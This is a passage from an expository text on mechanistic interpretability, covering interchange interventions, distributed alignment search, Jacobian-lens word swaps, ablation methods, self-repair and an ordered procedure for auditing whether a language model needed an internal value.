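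Four of the five outputs match, so the IIA is 80%. This score is less impressive than it sounds, because an intervention with no effect would score 40%. On the three pairs with a predicted change, the model matches two and an ineffective intervention matches none, so these pairs are worth reporting separately. The pairs with no predicted change can still reveal side effects of the replacement.

### Finding where the value is stored

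Overwriting a whole activation is a blunt method, because the activation at "webs" holds much more than the animal. Researchers would rather exchange only the part that encodes Z. If $h_b$ and $h_s$ are the base and source activations and $P$ is the projection onto some smaller subspace, the new activation is

$$h_{\text{new}} = h_b + P(h_s - h_b).$$

Suppose $h_b = (2, 0, 5)$ and $h_s = (0, 2, 9)$, and the first two numbers encode the animal. Replacing those two numbers in $h_b$ with the ones from $h_s$ gives the new activation, $(0, 2, 5)$. In a real model, the animal is unlikely to be encoded in a few numbers of its own. It may be encoded in a set of directions that involve thousands of numbers and that nobody knows in advance.

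Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for these directions by training. It starts from random directions at right angles to each other, performs interchange interventions along them on many pairs, and adjusts them to make the outputs match the predictions as often as possible, while keeping the network's weights fixed. The researcher then measures the IIA on pairs not used in training. Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced the method in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2024).

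*MIB* (Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark) compares DAS with other methods of choosing what to exchange. Three of these methods learn a mask that selects from a ready-made list of parts, which can be the activation's individual numbers, its principal components (the directions in which activations vary most), or the features of a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that re-expresses each activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. The simplest method exchanges the whole activation. Mueller and colleagues kept only inputs that the model answers correctly, so that the model's errors do not count against the method.

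One of their tasks is a multiple-choice question. They assume that the model first works out the position of the right option and then retrieves the letter printed there. To tell the two apart, they use source inputs whose position and letter both differ from the base question's. If the exchange moves the position, the model should output the letter printed at that position in the base question. If it moves the letter, the model should output the source's letter. Another task is adding two-digit numbers, where Z is whether to carry a one. No carry is needed in 30 + 47, so writing its value of Z into 17 + 25 should change the answer from 42 to 32. A third task uses facts about cities. The exchange should change one fact, such as the country a city is in, without disturbing what the model represents about the city's language or continent.

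The next table gives the IIA for Llama-3.1-8B at the layer where each method did best.

| What the method exchanges | Position of the right option | Country of a city | Carry in addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions trained by DAS | 93% | 61% | 66% |
| Selected numbers of the activation | 66% | 61% | 64% |
| Selected principal components | 76% | 57% | 61% |
| Selected autoencoder features | 66% | 55% | 60% |
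| Whole activation | 69% | 53% | 46% |

DAS did best overall, which is unsurprising because it is the only one of these methods that uses the predictions to build its directions. Selecting among sparse autoencoder features, which are popular units of analysis, worked no better than selecting among the activation's raw numbers.

No method found the carry convincingly. Because of how the test pairs were built, an intervention that does nothing would match about a quarter of the predictions. Mueller and colleagues describe the results for Gemma-2-2B as chance and those for Llama as faint signs of success. They suggest that the models may add without a carry, or may store it in a form that a set of straight directions cannot capture. A researcher therefore cannot tell from a low IIA whether the hypothesis about the algorithm is wrong or the search missed the variable.

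### When a fitted subspace succeeds for the wrong reason

A high IIA can mislead too. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023), Makelov, Lange and Nanda argue that exchanging a subspace can produce the predicted output by switching on a pathway that the model does not normally use. A network with three internal numbers is enough to see how. It receives $x$ and computes

$$h = (x, 0, x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3.$$

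The output always equals $x$, and it comes from $h_3$. No later step uses $h_1$. The second number is dormant: it would affect the output if it were nonzero, but it is 0 for every input.

Suppose the base input is 3, the source input is 5, and a researcher exchanges the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt2$. The difference between the two activations is (2, 0, 2), and its projection onto this direction is (1, 1, 0). The base activation (3, 0, 3) becomes (4, 1, 3), and the output is 2 + 3 = 5, as predicted. The IIA over all inputs would be 100%. Yet the exchange did not change $h_3$, the only number that carries $x$ to the output in an ordinary run. Instead, it moved information from $h_1$, which does not affect the output, into $h_2$, which is normally 0.

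Makelov and colleagues report the same effect in real language models when the task is completing a sentence with the right name or recalling facts. DAS is especially prone to this effect because its training searches for any directions that produce the predicted output, whether or not the model uses them.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who include developers of DAS, answered in 2024 with *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They say the definition of an illusion is too broad because it also covers explanations that everyone would find intuitive and want to keep. They attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their subspaces.

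The reply's first point is a fair warning against rejecting every subspace that has some component the later layers ignore. In a network with thousands of dimensions, few fitted directions will be free of such components. But the reply doesn't change the arithmetic above, and an auditor wants to know about ordinary runs. A matching output shows that writing to a subspace controls the answer, but showing that the model normally gets the answer from there takes a further check. In the small network, the check is to remove the part of the direction that the later layers ignore. This leaves only $h_2$, which is 0 in both runs, so the output stays at 3. If an exchange in a real model also loses its effect in this check, the researcher has probably found a dormant pathway.

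*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), by Sutter, Minder and colleagues, raises a more general objection. DAS rotates the activation, which is a linear operation, but the definition of an interchange intervention does not require a linear one. A researcher could pass the activation through any reversible function, exchange some of the resulting numbers and convert the result back. Sutter and colleagues prove that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, a sufficiently flexible function can align any network with any algorithm. In their experiments, such a function reached an IIA of 100% on a name-completion task in language models with random weights, which cannot do the task.

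This is possible because the algorithm can be in the function rather than in the network. If each input leaves a distinguishable activation, a powerful function can identify the input, calculate Z, and, after the exchange, search for an activation that makes the network output the desired answer. Reading has the same problem when a verbalizer solves the riddle itself.

Researchers can address this by allowing only linear maps and running the same search on a network with random weights as a control. A linear map can compute much less, although one that selects directions among thousands of dimensions still has many parameters to fit. If a model stores the carry in a non-linear form, a linear search will miss it, and a search flexible enough to find it might also find it where it doesn't exist. The proof and the random-weights result show that a high IIA means little unless the researcher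 also reports how flexible the map was and how well it did on a network that lacks the algorithm. They don't show that a linear subspace with a high IIA is spurious.

### Swapping words with the Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens offers directions that nobody fitted to the task. For each token in the vocabulary, the J-lens has a vector, which is the corresponding row of $W_U J_\ell$. To exchange a source word $s$ for a target word $t$, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* puts the two vectors side by side in a matrix $V = [v_s\; v_t]$, finds how much of each the activation contains, and exchanges the two amounts:

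$$c = V^{\dagger}h, \qquad h_{\text{new}} = h + \alpha\,V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big).$$

Here $V^\dagger$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$, $\sigma$ swaps the two entries of $c$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength, normally 1. The component of the activation orthogonal to both vectors stays the same.

For example, let $v_{\text{spider}} = (1,0,1)$, $v_{\text{ant}} = (0,1,1)$ and $h = (3,1,1)$. The activation $h$ is twice the spider vector plus (1, 1, −1), which is at right angles to both vectors, so $c = (2, 0)$. The swap changes $c$ to (0, 2) and the activation to (1, 3, 1). The pseudoinverse is necessary because the spider and ant vectors are not at right angles to each other. A dot product would give the activation a score of 2 for "ant", even though it contains no ant component. At $\alpha = 2$, the coordinates become (−2, 4), so the activation contains a negative amount of "spider", a state the model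 might never reach by itself.

The swap needs no source run, so it is much easier to apply to an arbitrary prompt than an interchange intervention. However, the new value is constructed, so the J-lens vector for "ant" may not match the representation the model would form if it had read about ants.

On the spider prompt, Anthropic's researchers swapped the internal value "spider" for "ant" at all token positions, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's most likely answer changed from 8 to 6. They then tried 50 two-hop prompts, choosing each replacement at random from the same category as the true intermediate value. The predicted answer became the most likely one in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. With 50 prompts, a measured rate of 70% is compatible with a true rate of about 56% to 81%, so the difference between the models may be due to chance. Swaps along logit-lens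 or tuned-lens vectors produced the predicted answer less often in all three models.

These results do not depend entirely on using the J-lens to find the intermediate value. For 90 two-hop prompts, the researchers also built a separate vector for each value by averaging activations over prompts that imply it in different ways. They split each vector into a part made of a few J-lens vectors, which typically held 10% to 15% of its variance, and a remainder. Swapping the J-lens part redirected 61% of the answers. Swapping the remainder redirected 28%, but only 6% when the researchers held the J-lens part at its original values. The J-lens part therefore accounts for most of the vector's influence on the answer, even though it holds little of the variance.

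Another experiment tested whether the same vector works for different questions. The prompts included questions about France's capital, main language and continent. Exchanging "France" for "China" inside the model, in the same way each time, produced China's capital, language and continent. The full test covered four categories (countries, months, animals and number words), each with four questions and twelve ordered pairs of values, for a total of 192 trials. The predicted answer ranked first in 76 trials (40%). Doubling the strength of the exchange raised this to 101 (53%).

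Sutter and colleagues' objection has little force against the J-lens vectors, because no one trained them on these prompts. The worry about dormant pathways is harder to dismiss. In the small network above, the derivative of the output with respect to $h$ is (0, 2, 1), so a direction computed from derivatives excludes $h_1$, which doesn't affect the output, but includes the dormant $h_2$. Replacing input 3's component along this direction with input 5's changes $h$ to (3, 0.8, 3.4) and gives an output of 5, with 80% of the change passing through $h_2$. A successful J-lens swap therefore shows that the later layers respond to the word as predicted, but they may do so only partly through the usual route.

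### Whether the vector already carries the answer

The swap could also succeed for a simpler reason, without any two-step reasoning. The vector for "spider" might contain some of the vector for "8", and the one for "ant" some of the vector for "6". If each share is 0.3, moving two units from "spider" to "ant" would remove 0.6 units of "8" and add 0.6 units of "6". That could change the answer even if no layer looks up how many legs an ant has.

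Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, describes a subtler version in *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* (2026), which Anthropic had asked him to write. His example is a question about the capital of the country that makes champagne. The model may have a general direction for French things and another for capital cities, and their sum may point to "Paris". In that case, the model would work out "French" and "capital" in parallel and add them, without looking up the capital of France.

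The test with France and China rules out only the simplest form of this explanation, in which the vector contains nothing but "Beijing", because such a vector could not also produce "Chinese" and "Asia". A general direction for Chinese things could still produce all three, depending on whether the prompt includes "capital", "language" or "continent".

Anthropic's researchers compared swapping intermediate values, such as "spider" and "ant", with swapping answers, such as "8" and "6", at different depths in the model. If the intermediate swap worked only because of a hidden answer component, both swaps should begin to work at the same depth. In Sonnet 4.5, the intermediate swap began to work earlier, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. This is the expected result if the model first finds the animal and then uses it to find the number.

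Nanda accepts this as evidence against both versions and calls the swaps on multi-step questions more compelling than the readouts. But when he and two colleagues reproduced the method on the open model Qwen3.6-27B, swapping the answer was about as effective as swapping the intermediate value on some of the prompts he examined. The parallel explanation remains possible for those prompts.

The depth test is limited because it covers only trials in which the swap succeeded, and some prompts could have no gap even with a median of 17%. It also assumes that the J-lens vector for the answer changes the answer at least as effectively as any trace of the answer inside the vector for the intermediate value. If the lens reads "8" poorly in the middle layers, the answer swap would start working late for that reason alone. An auditor who relies on a swap would benefit from running both versions on the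 prompt in question, and from using questions whose answers have no natural association with the value, such as the number of letters in the animal's name.

### What a failed swap may mean

A success rate of 40% or 70% leaves many failures, and some of them occur because the model didn't use the value on that prompt. Anthropic's researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish that never name the language, and exchanged "Spanish" for "French" inside the model. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. When asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. This pattern held across eight passages, and the J-lens listed the language about equally often in both tasks. In the continuation task, the word was decodable, but the model didn't use it in that form. It must still have represented the language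 somehow to write in Spanish.

Other failures have more to do with the swap. In the 192 trials, they were concentrated where the J-lens vector of the original word was only weakly present. Countries had the strongest presence and the best results, while number words had the weakest presence and poor results. This is unsurprising because, in the formula, the size of the change depends on the difference between the two coordinates, so exchanging them does almost nothing when both are close to zero. The researchers could not tell whether the model handles small numbers outside the part of the activation that the J-lens reads, or whether its working representation of them points in a different direction from the number tokens.

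Nanda expects errors in the J-lens vectors to cause more problems in interventions than in readouts. An imperfect vector removes only part of the concept, and raising the intervention's strength to compensate also increases the effect of whatever else the vector contains.

The result of a swap can also depend on the layer where it is made. *MicroLens* (2026) studied swaps on Gemma-3-4B-it, a small open model, with prompts that ask for the opposite of a word. Replacing "undue" with "rural" made the model answer "urban", but only at layers 18 to 20. At layer 12, the J-lens still listed formatting tokens for both words, so the swap had nothing meaningful to exchange. From layer 21 on, later token positions already carried the original word, so changing it at its own position came too late. No layer worked for "comfortable" and "unfold". The J-lens first ranked "comfortable" among its top five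 words at layer 23, when the other positions already carried it. The word was in the prompt, so the model had it from the start, and this failure is due to the lens.

Independent tests on open models suggest that Anthropic's success rates are not unique to Claude. In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) wrote their own version of the experiments and ran them on Qwen3.6-27B. Two-hop swaps succeeded in 52% of cases, and the test with countries, months, animals and numbers succeeded in 42% of 192 trials, compared with Anthropic's 40%. Without any intervention, Qwen answered only 63% of the two-hop prompts correctly, so some of its failures probably come from facts it didn't know. However, Qwen never reported a concept injected into it, whereas Claude did so in most trials.

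Wang and Reid also tested two looped models, which show how a model can undo a swap. Ouro-2.6B runs its layers four times. Making the swap during the second loop only succeeded in 21% of 192 trials, and continuing it through loop four raised that to 38%. In the failed trials with the single swap, the predicted answer reached a median rank of 7 by the end of the second loop, then fell to 44 by the end of the fourth, while the original answer returned to first place because the model had worked out the original value again from the prompt. Someone who saw only the final answer might have concluded that the value was irrelevant.

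A further difficulty in the same model is that the J-lens vectors for different months overlap strongly, with an average cosine of 0.67 compared with 0.36 for countries, so exchanging two months changes less of the activation. Country swaps succeeded in about 30 of 48 trials whichever loops the researchers chose, while month swaps succeeded in none when made early and in 12 when made late. On the other looped model, Huginn-0125, only 13% of the 192 swaps succeeded, but the model also answered only 44% of the unmodified questions correctly.

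Neuronpedia's *Jacobian Lens*, a public interface for these experiments, notes that swaps on smaller models easily become too strong and need fewer layers. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports a negative result on a much older model, but it tests whether the lens improves the reading of early layers, not swaps.

Because the strength and layers affect the result so much, a researcher can raise the success rate by trying several settings and keeping the best. *MicroLens* used a strength of 4 for the swap from "undue" to "rural", and Anthropic's figure rose from 76 to 101 when the strength doubled. Researchers should choose the settings using prompts that aren't in the test. Trying the same settings on pairs of unrelated words would also help, by showing how often a swap of that size changes the answer at all.

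### From many prompts to one run

Auditors often want to explain a single event, such as why a model gave one harmful answer, but the success rates above are measured over sets of prompts. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two using Judea Pearl's ranking of causal claims, in which evidence for a weaker kind of claim does not establish a stronger one. The weakest are claims of association, which are about two things occurring together, as when a probe predicts refusals from activations. Interventional claims are about the average effect of changing the activations over a set of prompts. Counterfactual claims, the strongest, are about what would have happened in one particular case if the activation had been different.

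An average can hide large differences between runs. Suppose a swap raises the score of the predicted answer by 2 points on average. The score may rise by 2 on every prompt, or by 4 on half of them and not at all on the rest. If the harmful answer came from a prompt where the swap has no effect, the explanation of that answer is false even though the average is correct. If the swap works on 70% of 50 prompts, the estimated chance that it works on another prompt drawn the same way is 70%. The prompt behind an incident is rarely drawn that way, because it came to the auditor's attention after something unusual happened.

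Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. Language models are a relatively favourable case, though, because a forward pass can be repeated. An auditor who has the weights and the exact input can rerun the incident with the swap and see whether the answer changes as predicted. If it does, this supports the claim that the intervention would have changed the answer in that run, which is what Joshi and colleagues say such a result can show. It doesn't show that the same swap would work on other inputs. It also doesn't prove that the vector stands for exactly the concept in its label, because a vector that mixes "ant" with "insect" could also produce 6.

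Rerunning a long response is harder because the model samples each token at random from its probabilities, so two runs can diverge without any intervention. A swap may also change an early word, which then influences the rest of the response. Nanda thinks interventions on sampled text are less reliable because they may work simply by making the model more or less likely to say a certain word. The auditor can avoid much of this problem by keeping the recorded text fixed up to the decisive token and comparing that token's probabilities with and without the swap.

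## Testing whether the model needed the value

A successful swap shows that the model uses a value, but the model might have given the same answer without it. Replacing "spider" with "ant" can outweigh a stored link from webs and legs to 8, but if "spider" is only deleted, that link can still produce 8. A second copy of "spider" at another token position could also lead to the same answer. To test whether the model needed the value, a researcher has to remove it, check that the removal didn't break anything else, and block the routes by which the model could recover it.

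### Ways to remove a value

An ablation removes a component or direction from the activations and must put some value in its place. Zero ablation puts in 0. Mean ablation puts in the average over many prompts, which *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) calls a mean intervention. Resample ablation puts in the value from another prompt, usually a random one. Resample ablation is the same operation as an interchange intervention, but the researcher predicts only that the old answer will disappear, not which new one will replace it.

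These methods suit a whole component, such as a single neuron or an attention head (one of the parallel units that make up an attention layer). A value like "spider" may instead lie along a direction that many components write to. If $u$ is that direction, scaled to length 1, one can project it out:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h - (h \cdot u)\,u.$$

Every activation then has coordinate 0 along $u$, so that coordinate no longer distinguishes a spider prompt from any other, though other directions may still do so. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues dealt with this in *Amnesic Probing* (2021) by repeating the projection. They trained a linear probe for a property such as a word's part of speech, projected out the direction it used, trained a new probe on what was left, and continued until no linear probe could read the property. Then they measured how much worse the language model BERT became at predicting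 words. How well a probe could originally read a property was a poor guide to how much removing it worsened BERT's predictions.

Amnesic probing is an imperfect test of whether the model needed a value. It removes only what a linear probe can find, and the later layers are not linear, so they may still extract the property. Each round also removes any other information that lies along the same direction. After twenty rounds of removing "spider", the activation may have lost much of its information about animals in general, so a wrong answer would not show that the model needed "spider" in particular.

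### When the replacement is not neutral

The number put in place of the removed value can itself carry information. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all the replacement methods on one scale. They studied models that judge statements true or false, and paired each statement with a version that has the opposite truth value. If a neuron's activation is $a(x)$ on the statement and $a(x')$ on its partner, then replacing it with $v$ amounts to a dose of

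$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}, \qquad m = \frac{a(x)+a(x')}{2}, \qquad \Delta = a(x') - a(x).$$

At $\lambda = 1$ the neuron has its ordinary value, at $\lambda = -1$ it has the value from the paired statement, and it is neutral between the two verdicts only at $\lambda = 0$. Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on the false version, so the neutral value is 4. Zero ablation then gives $\lambda = -2$, which pushes the neuron twice as far towards "false" as the false statement would. This reverses and exaggerates the signal, though a researcher may think it has been removed. If the average over the dataset is 5, mean ablation gives $\lambda = 0.5$ and leaves half the signal in place. Resampling from another true statement might leave nearly all of it.

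The neutral midpoint is easy to find for a variable with two values. A value like "spider" has dozens of alternatives, and each would give a different midpoint, so an auditor would do better to try several replacements and check whether the results agree.

A replacement can also put the network into a state that no ordinary input produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds that this happens often, across many methods. The difference can be harmless if it doesn't affect what later layers compute, but it can also activate pathways that are normally inactive. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) lists attempts to limit the problem, including ablations that search for the least distorting replacement.

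One can also measure how unusual the new activation is. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for models that score other models' answers, records the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of each component's ordinary activations and computes the Mahalanobis distance

$$D = \sqrt{(a-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(a-\mu)}.$$

By default, the library flags any activation whose Mahalanobis distance from the mean is above 2. For a single number, that means more than two standard deviations. But the typical distance grows with the square root of the number of dimensions, so with 768 dimensions an ordinary activation would have a distance of about 28. An auditor should therefore set the threshold using ordinary activations that weren't used to estimate $\mu$ and $\Sigma$. The library also labels a flagged activation as a likely artefact if it has a large effect on the output. Removing a value that the model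 needs also has a large effect, so this label is only a reason to repeat the test with another method.

### Controls for general damage

If the model stops answering 8 after an ablation, the ablation may have removed the information about the animal, or it may have damaged the model so badly that it can't answer anything. The usual control is to make a change of the same size along a random direction. If the model still answers 8, the ablation's effect depends on its direction and not just its size.

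A random change of the same size as the ablation can still do much less damage, because later layers may barely respond to a random direction. Ferrara (2026) makes this point in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, a study of whether models can report changes to their own activations. His design calls for random changes that disrupt the output as much as the real intervention does, but he achieved this for only one of his eight models and overshot for another. To test whether a model needed a value, an auditor could strengthen the random change until it harms predictions on unrelated text as much as the ablation does. If the random change then also makes the model fail the spider prompt, the ablation is weak evidence that the model needed the spider value.

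Another control is to test the model on tasks that don't need the removed value. With "spider" removed, the model should still answer that a bee has six legs and write grammatical English.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* combines such controls in an experiment with 63 sentences that imply something without naming it, such as one about a trip with croissants and the Louvre. The researchers asked the model either to name the implied country or to name any country except that one, and then removed the J-lens vector for "France". In the early part of the layers where the lens gives meaningful words, the removal hardly affected naming, but the model failed to avoid France about five times as often. Removing another country's vector with the same strength had a much smaller effect. At this depth, the model therefore needed the value to avoid France but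 hardly needed it to name France. In later layers, removing "France" made the model less likely to say the word under either instruction.

### When later layers make up for the loss

Even a clean removal may change little because the rest of the network compensates. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated attention layers while a model recalled facts and found that another layer then contributed more to the answer. They hadn't expected this in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so encourages backups. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same kind of compensation for individual attention heads and on ordinary text. The repair was imperfect and noisy, and the amount of repair varied from head to head.

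One explanation is that the compensating parts were already active. Ahmad and colleagues argue that some later neurons constantly work against an earlier signal, so they seem to help when the signal disappears. They describe a neuron's contribution to the correct verdict as a straight line:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda.$$

For example, a neuron with own = 1 and $\gamma = -3$ contributes −2 in the ordinary run, so it opposes the correct verdict. If an earlier neuron contributes 5, the two together give 3. When a researcher sets the earlier neuron to its neutral value, its 5 points disappear, but the later neuron's contribution rises from −2 to 1. The total therefore falls by only 2 points, from 3 to 1.

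In four instruction-tuned models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, one or two neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the effect on the verdict. Of 81 later components that these neurons could influence, 68 responded roughly linearly, and 52 of those worked against the signal. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the responses at doses in between. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that self-repair has a single explanation. Their evidence is good for the components they examined, but they chose components whose output weights favour or suppress words for truth and falsity. All the tests concern true/false verdicts, except those on ten heads in GPT-2.

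A model can also compensate by recomputing the value, as the looped model Ouro did after swaps that covered only one loop. Wang and Reid found that the effect of an ablation fades in the same way, so an ablation has to cover every remaining loop.

These two kinds of repair lead to different conclusions about whether the model needed "spider". If the model rebuilds "spider" and then answers 8, it may well need that value, and the ablation failed to keep it out. If "spider" stays absent and the stored link is now enough to produce 8 because the opposition to it is gone, the model didn't need "spider" for this answer. The output is the same in both cases, but the auditor can tell them apart by applying the reading tool again at later layers of the ablated run and checking whether "spider" comes back.

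The removal may also have been incomplete. Wang and Reid report one case in which removing one J-lens direction had no effect, but removing ten did.

### Clamping a route shut

Clamping helps to find out which route an effect takes. A researcher changes one part of the activations and sees the answer change, but suspects that the effect passes through another part. They repeat the change while holding that other part at its values from the unmodified run. If the effect disappears, it depended on a change in the part they held fixed. With J-lens vectors, and in the same notation as the swap, the operation at each layer and position is

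$$h_{\text{new}} = h + V\big(c_{\text{clean}} - V^{\dagger}h\big),$$

where the columns of $V$ are the J-lens vectors of the chosen words and $c_{\text{clean}}$ holds their amounts in the unmodified run.

In a test on 90 two-hop prompts, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* split a separately built vector for each intermediate value, such as "China", into a J-lens part and a remainder. Swapping only the J-lens part redirected 61% of answers, about the same as swapping the plain J-lens vectors for the two words being swapped (60%).

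Swapping only the remainder redirected 28% of the answers, or about 25 of 90. When the researchers repeated this swap while clamping the J-lens vectors that belong to the original value, including the one for its name, only 6% of answers changed, or about 5 of 90. Most of the remainder's effect therefore depended on later layers turning the new value into J-lens form, so the 28% is not strong evidence of a second, weaker copy of the value outside the part that the lens can read. A similar test on verbal reports, where the model had to name an item it had been told to think of, had a similar result. Swapping the part outside the J-lens vectors brought the new item into the model's five most likely answers in 5% of trials, and clamping reduced this to zero.

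However, besides blocking a route, the clamp holds the J-lens part at "China", which still supports the old answer. If the remainder added 1 point to the new answer through a direct route and the clamped part added 3 to the old one, the old answer would win and researchers would miss the direct route. Clamping the J-lens part at a neutral value instead would show whether the remainder can produce the new answer when the J-lens part isn't supporting the old one. The 6% figure also doesn't show whether the model needs the J-lens part, which researchers have to test by removing it.

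### A readable value that the task does not use

A value can be readable in every condition of an experiment but affect the output in only some of them. In the clearest case, a swap from "Spanish" to "French" changed the author that Sonnet 4.5 named but not the language in which it continued the passage. The full experiment had four kinds of task: naming the passage's language, answering a question that depends on it, continuing the passage, and saying whether the passage switches language partway through. Anthropic's researchers made the swap only at the tokens of the question.

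After the swap, the model named French as the language. Its word for "hello" changed from "Hola" to "Bonjour", and its answer for the currency used before the euro changed from the peseta to the franc. Over eight passages, these two kinds of answer followed the swap in essentially every trial. But the model still detected a French sentence the researchers had inserted into the Spanish passage. If it had relied on the swapped value to do this, it should have treated the French sentence as fitting the passage.

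The J-lens listed "Spanish" about equally often in all four tasks, so an auditor who saw the word during the continuation and inferred that the model was using it to keep writing in Spanish would be wrong. The swap didn't change the passage's tokens, so the model may have taken the language from them. The experiment shows which tasks use the swapped copy of the value, but not where the other copy is.

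Line length is different, because it appears in the J-lens only when the model has to answer a question about it. The researchers showed the model eleven passages with line breaks at a fixed width and gave it three tasks. When the model had to continue the passage, it broke its lines at about the right column, yet the J-lens listed almost no numbers. Swapping every count in the forties for the matching count in the sixties didn't move the line breaks. When the researchers asked for the line length of one passage, number words appeared at twenty positions, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked for only the first letter of the number, the count appeared at even more positions, although the model never had to write it, and the swap changed the answer from F to S.

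An auditor who asks the model how long its lines are and then reads "46" from the activations learns what the model computes when asked. The activations may not have held the value in that form during the original run, so the auditor also has to read the activations from that run. Finding no value there would not rule out that the model used line length, since the model broke its lines correctly while the lens showed no count.

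### What removing the strongest lens directions impairs

The swaps with language and line length changed one value at a time. Anthropic's researchers also tested more broadly what a model can do without the content that the J-lens reads. At each token position, across a band of layers, they projected out the ten strongest J-lens directions. They kept the direction for any word among the ten most likely next tokens in the ordinary run, to avoid deleting the answer itself. Light, medium and heavy versions of the ablation covered different ranges of layers.

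Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on two-hop questions fell from near-perfect to almost zero under the heavy version of the ablation. On ordinary text, the ablation disturbed most next-word predictions far less. The predictions that changed often depended on something the model had to infer from context, such as the nationality of the botanist behind a species name. In those cases, the model wrote a plausible but more generic continuation.

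| Little affected, even by heavy ablation | Well below unmodified Haiku 4.5, a smaller model |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMLU) | Two-hop questions |
| Finding the odd one out | Trivia questions (TriviaQA) |
| Copying an answer out of a text (SQuAD) | Completing analogies |
| Judging sentiment | Decoding a Caesar cipher |
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | Summarising, translating and writing sonnets |

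The researchers interpret this as a difference between shallow or automatic tasks and tasks that require internal reasoning. A simpler distinction also fits the table, since the model chooses from given options or copies from the text in every task on the left and has to use its own words in every task on the right. J-lens directions are constructed to make the model more likely to say a word now or later. The ablation exempted only the most likely next tokens, so it may have removed words that the model was going to write a little later.

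That can't be the whole explanation, because the answer to a two-hop question is the next word and should usually have been exempt. The model's performance on school mathematics problems also fell much less when it wrote out its steps than when it answered directly, even though writing them out takes many more words. This supports the view that the ablation removes intermediate results, which the model can partly replace by writing them down. But the ablation removes everything the lens lists most strongly, so we can't use it to tell whether an answer depended on one particular word in the list.

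### Selective features need not be the important ones

*From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) tested whether an auditor choosing which component to remove should start with the one that responds most exclusively to the concept. It proposes five stages for checking an internal feature: stating in advance what would count as success, extracting candidate features, intervening on them, testing them on changed prompts, and measuring how they perform as monitors in use.

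Munigety applied these stages to GPT-2 small, using sentences such as "When Mary and Tom went to the store, Tom gave a book to", where the right continuation is "Mary". For each of sixteen names, a sparse autoencoder trained on layer 9 had at least one feature that was strongly active when the name was the right answer and weakly active when it was the wrong one. The right name normally scored about 3.8 higher than the wrong one. Ablating a single feature reduced this gap by 0.67 on average, and only on prompts where the feature's name was the right answer. After Munigety ablated fifteen features together, the model still answered 98% of prompts correctly.

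That last result suggests that the features contribute to the answer without being needed, but the evidence is weaker than it sounds because the ten strongest features belong to ten different names. On any one prompt, the fifteen ablations therefore probably removed only one or two features related to the right answer, while dozens of others remained active. Removing everything in the activation that distinguishes Mary from Tom would be a harder test.

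Among the ten strongest features, selectivity and causal effect had a correlation of −0.56. The features for Sid and Eve were by far the most selective and had the smallest effects, while those for Jane, Tom and Mary were moderately selective and had the largest. Munigety writes that the three most selective features had the three smallest effects, but in his own figures the feature for Dan, the least selective of all, had a smaller effect (0.41) than the one for Adam (0.52). With only ten features, the correlation is also compatible with no relationship (the 95% interval runs from about −0.88 to 0.10). The measured effects aren't stable either. Ablating Sid's feature caused a loss of 0.34 points in this comparison and 0.85 on the ordinary prompts of a later stage. An auditor therefore has good reason not to rank features by selectivity, but these data don't establish that the most selective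 features matter least.

The tests on changed prompts are more informative. When Munigety reworded the sentence frame, the features remained active and still separated the names perfectly, but the average effect of ablating one fell from 0.89 to 0.42, and for Sid's feature it fell to 0.08. A feature can therefore remain a good detector on prompts where the model hardly uses it. Joshi and colleagues note more generally that an ablation supports a claim only about that kind of ablation on the prompts tested, and doesn't show that the researcher has found the only place where the model does the computation.

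### The order of the tests

The order matters because the result of one test affects how an auditor should interpret the next.

1. Before intervening, write down the answer that a swap should produce, the tasks that should fail without the value, and the tasks that should survive.
2. Read the value from the run under investigation and compare the result with a text-only guesser. If the tool does no better, there is little reason to believe that it has found the right direction to intervene on.
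3. Swap the value. This should come before any removal, because a successful swap shows that the later layers respond to the direction. If a removal then has no effect, the likely reason is another route or an incomplete removal, and not a meaningless direction.
4. Remove the value with at least two kinds of replacement, and run the random control and the tasks that should survive. If the answer fails both times while the controls hold, the model needed the value on these prompts.
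5. If the answer survives, apply the reading tool to the later layers of the ablated run. If the value has returned, extend the removal to later layers, other token positions and further directions until it stays away.
6. If the answer survives even then, look for a second route and block it, first alone and then together with the value. An answer that fails only when both are gone had two sufficient routes, and the model needed neither of them by itself.
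7. Repeat the decisive test on reworded prompts. If the effect shrinks as much as it did for Sid's feature, the claim of need holds only for the original wording.

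## Recovering the steps of a calculation

Arithmetic suits these tests because anyone can work out which intermediate values a method should produce, and what the answer should be if one of them changed. Researchers have traced intermediate values convincingly in short sums and in small models trained on word problems. Recovered steps are much harder to tell from plausible guesses in competition problems and real audit incidents.

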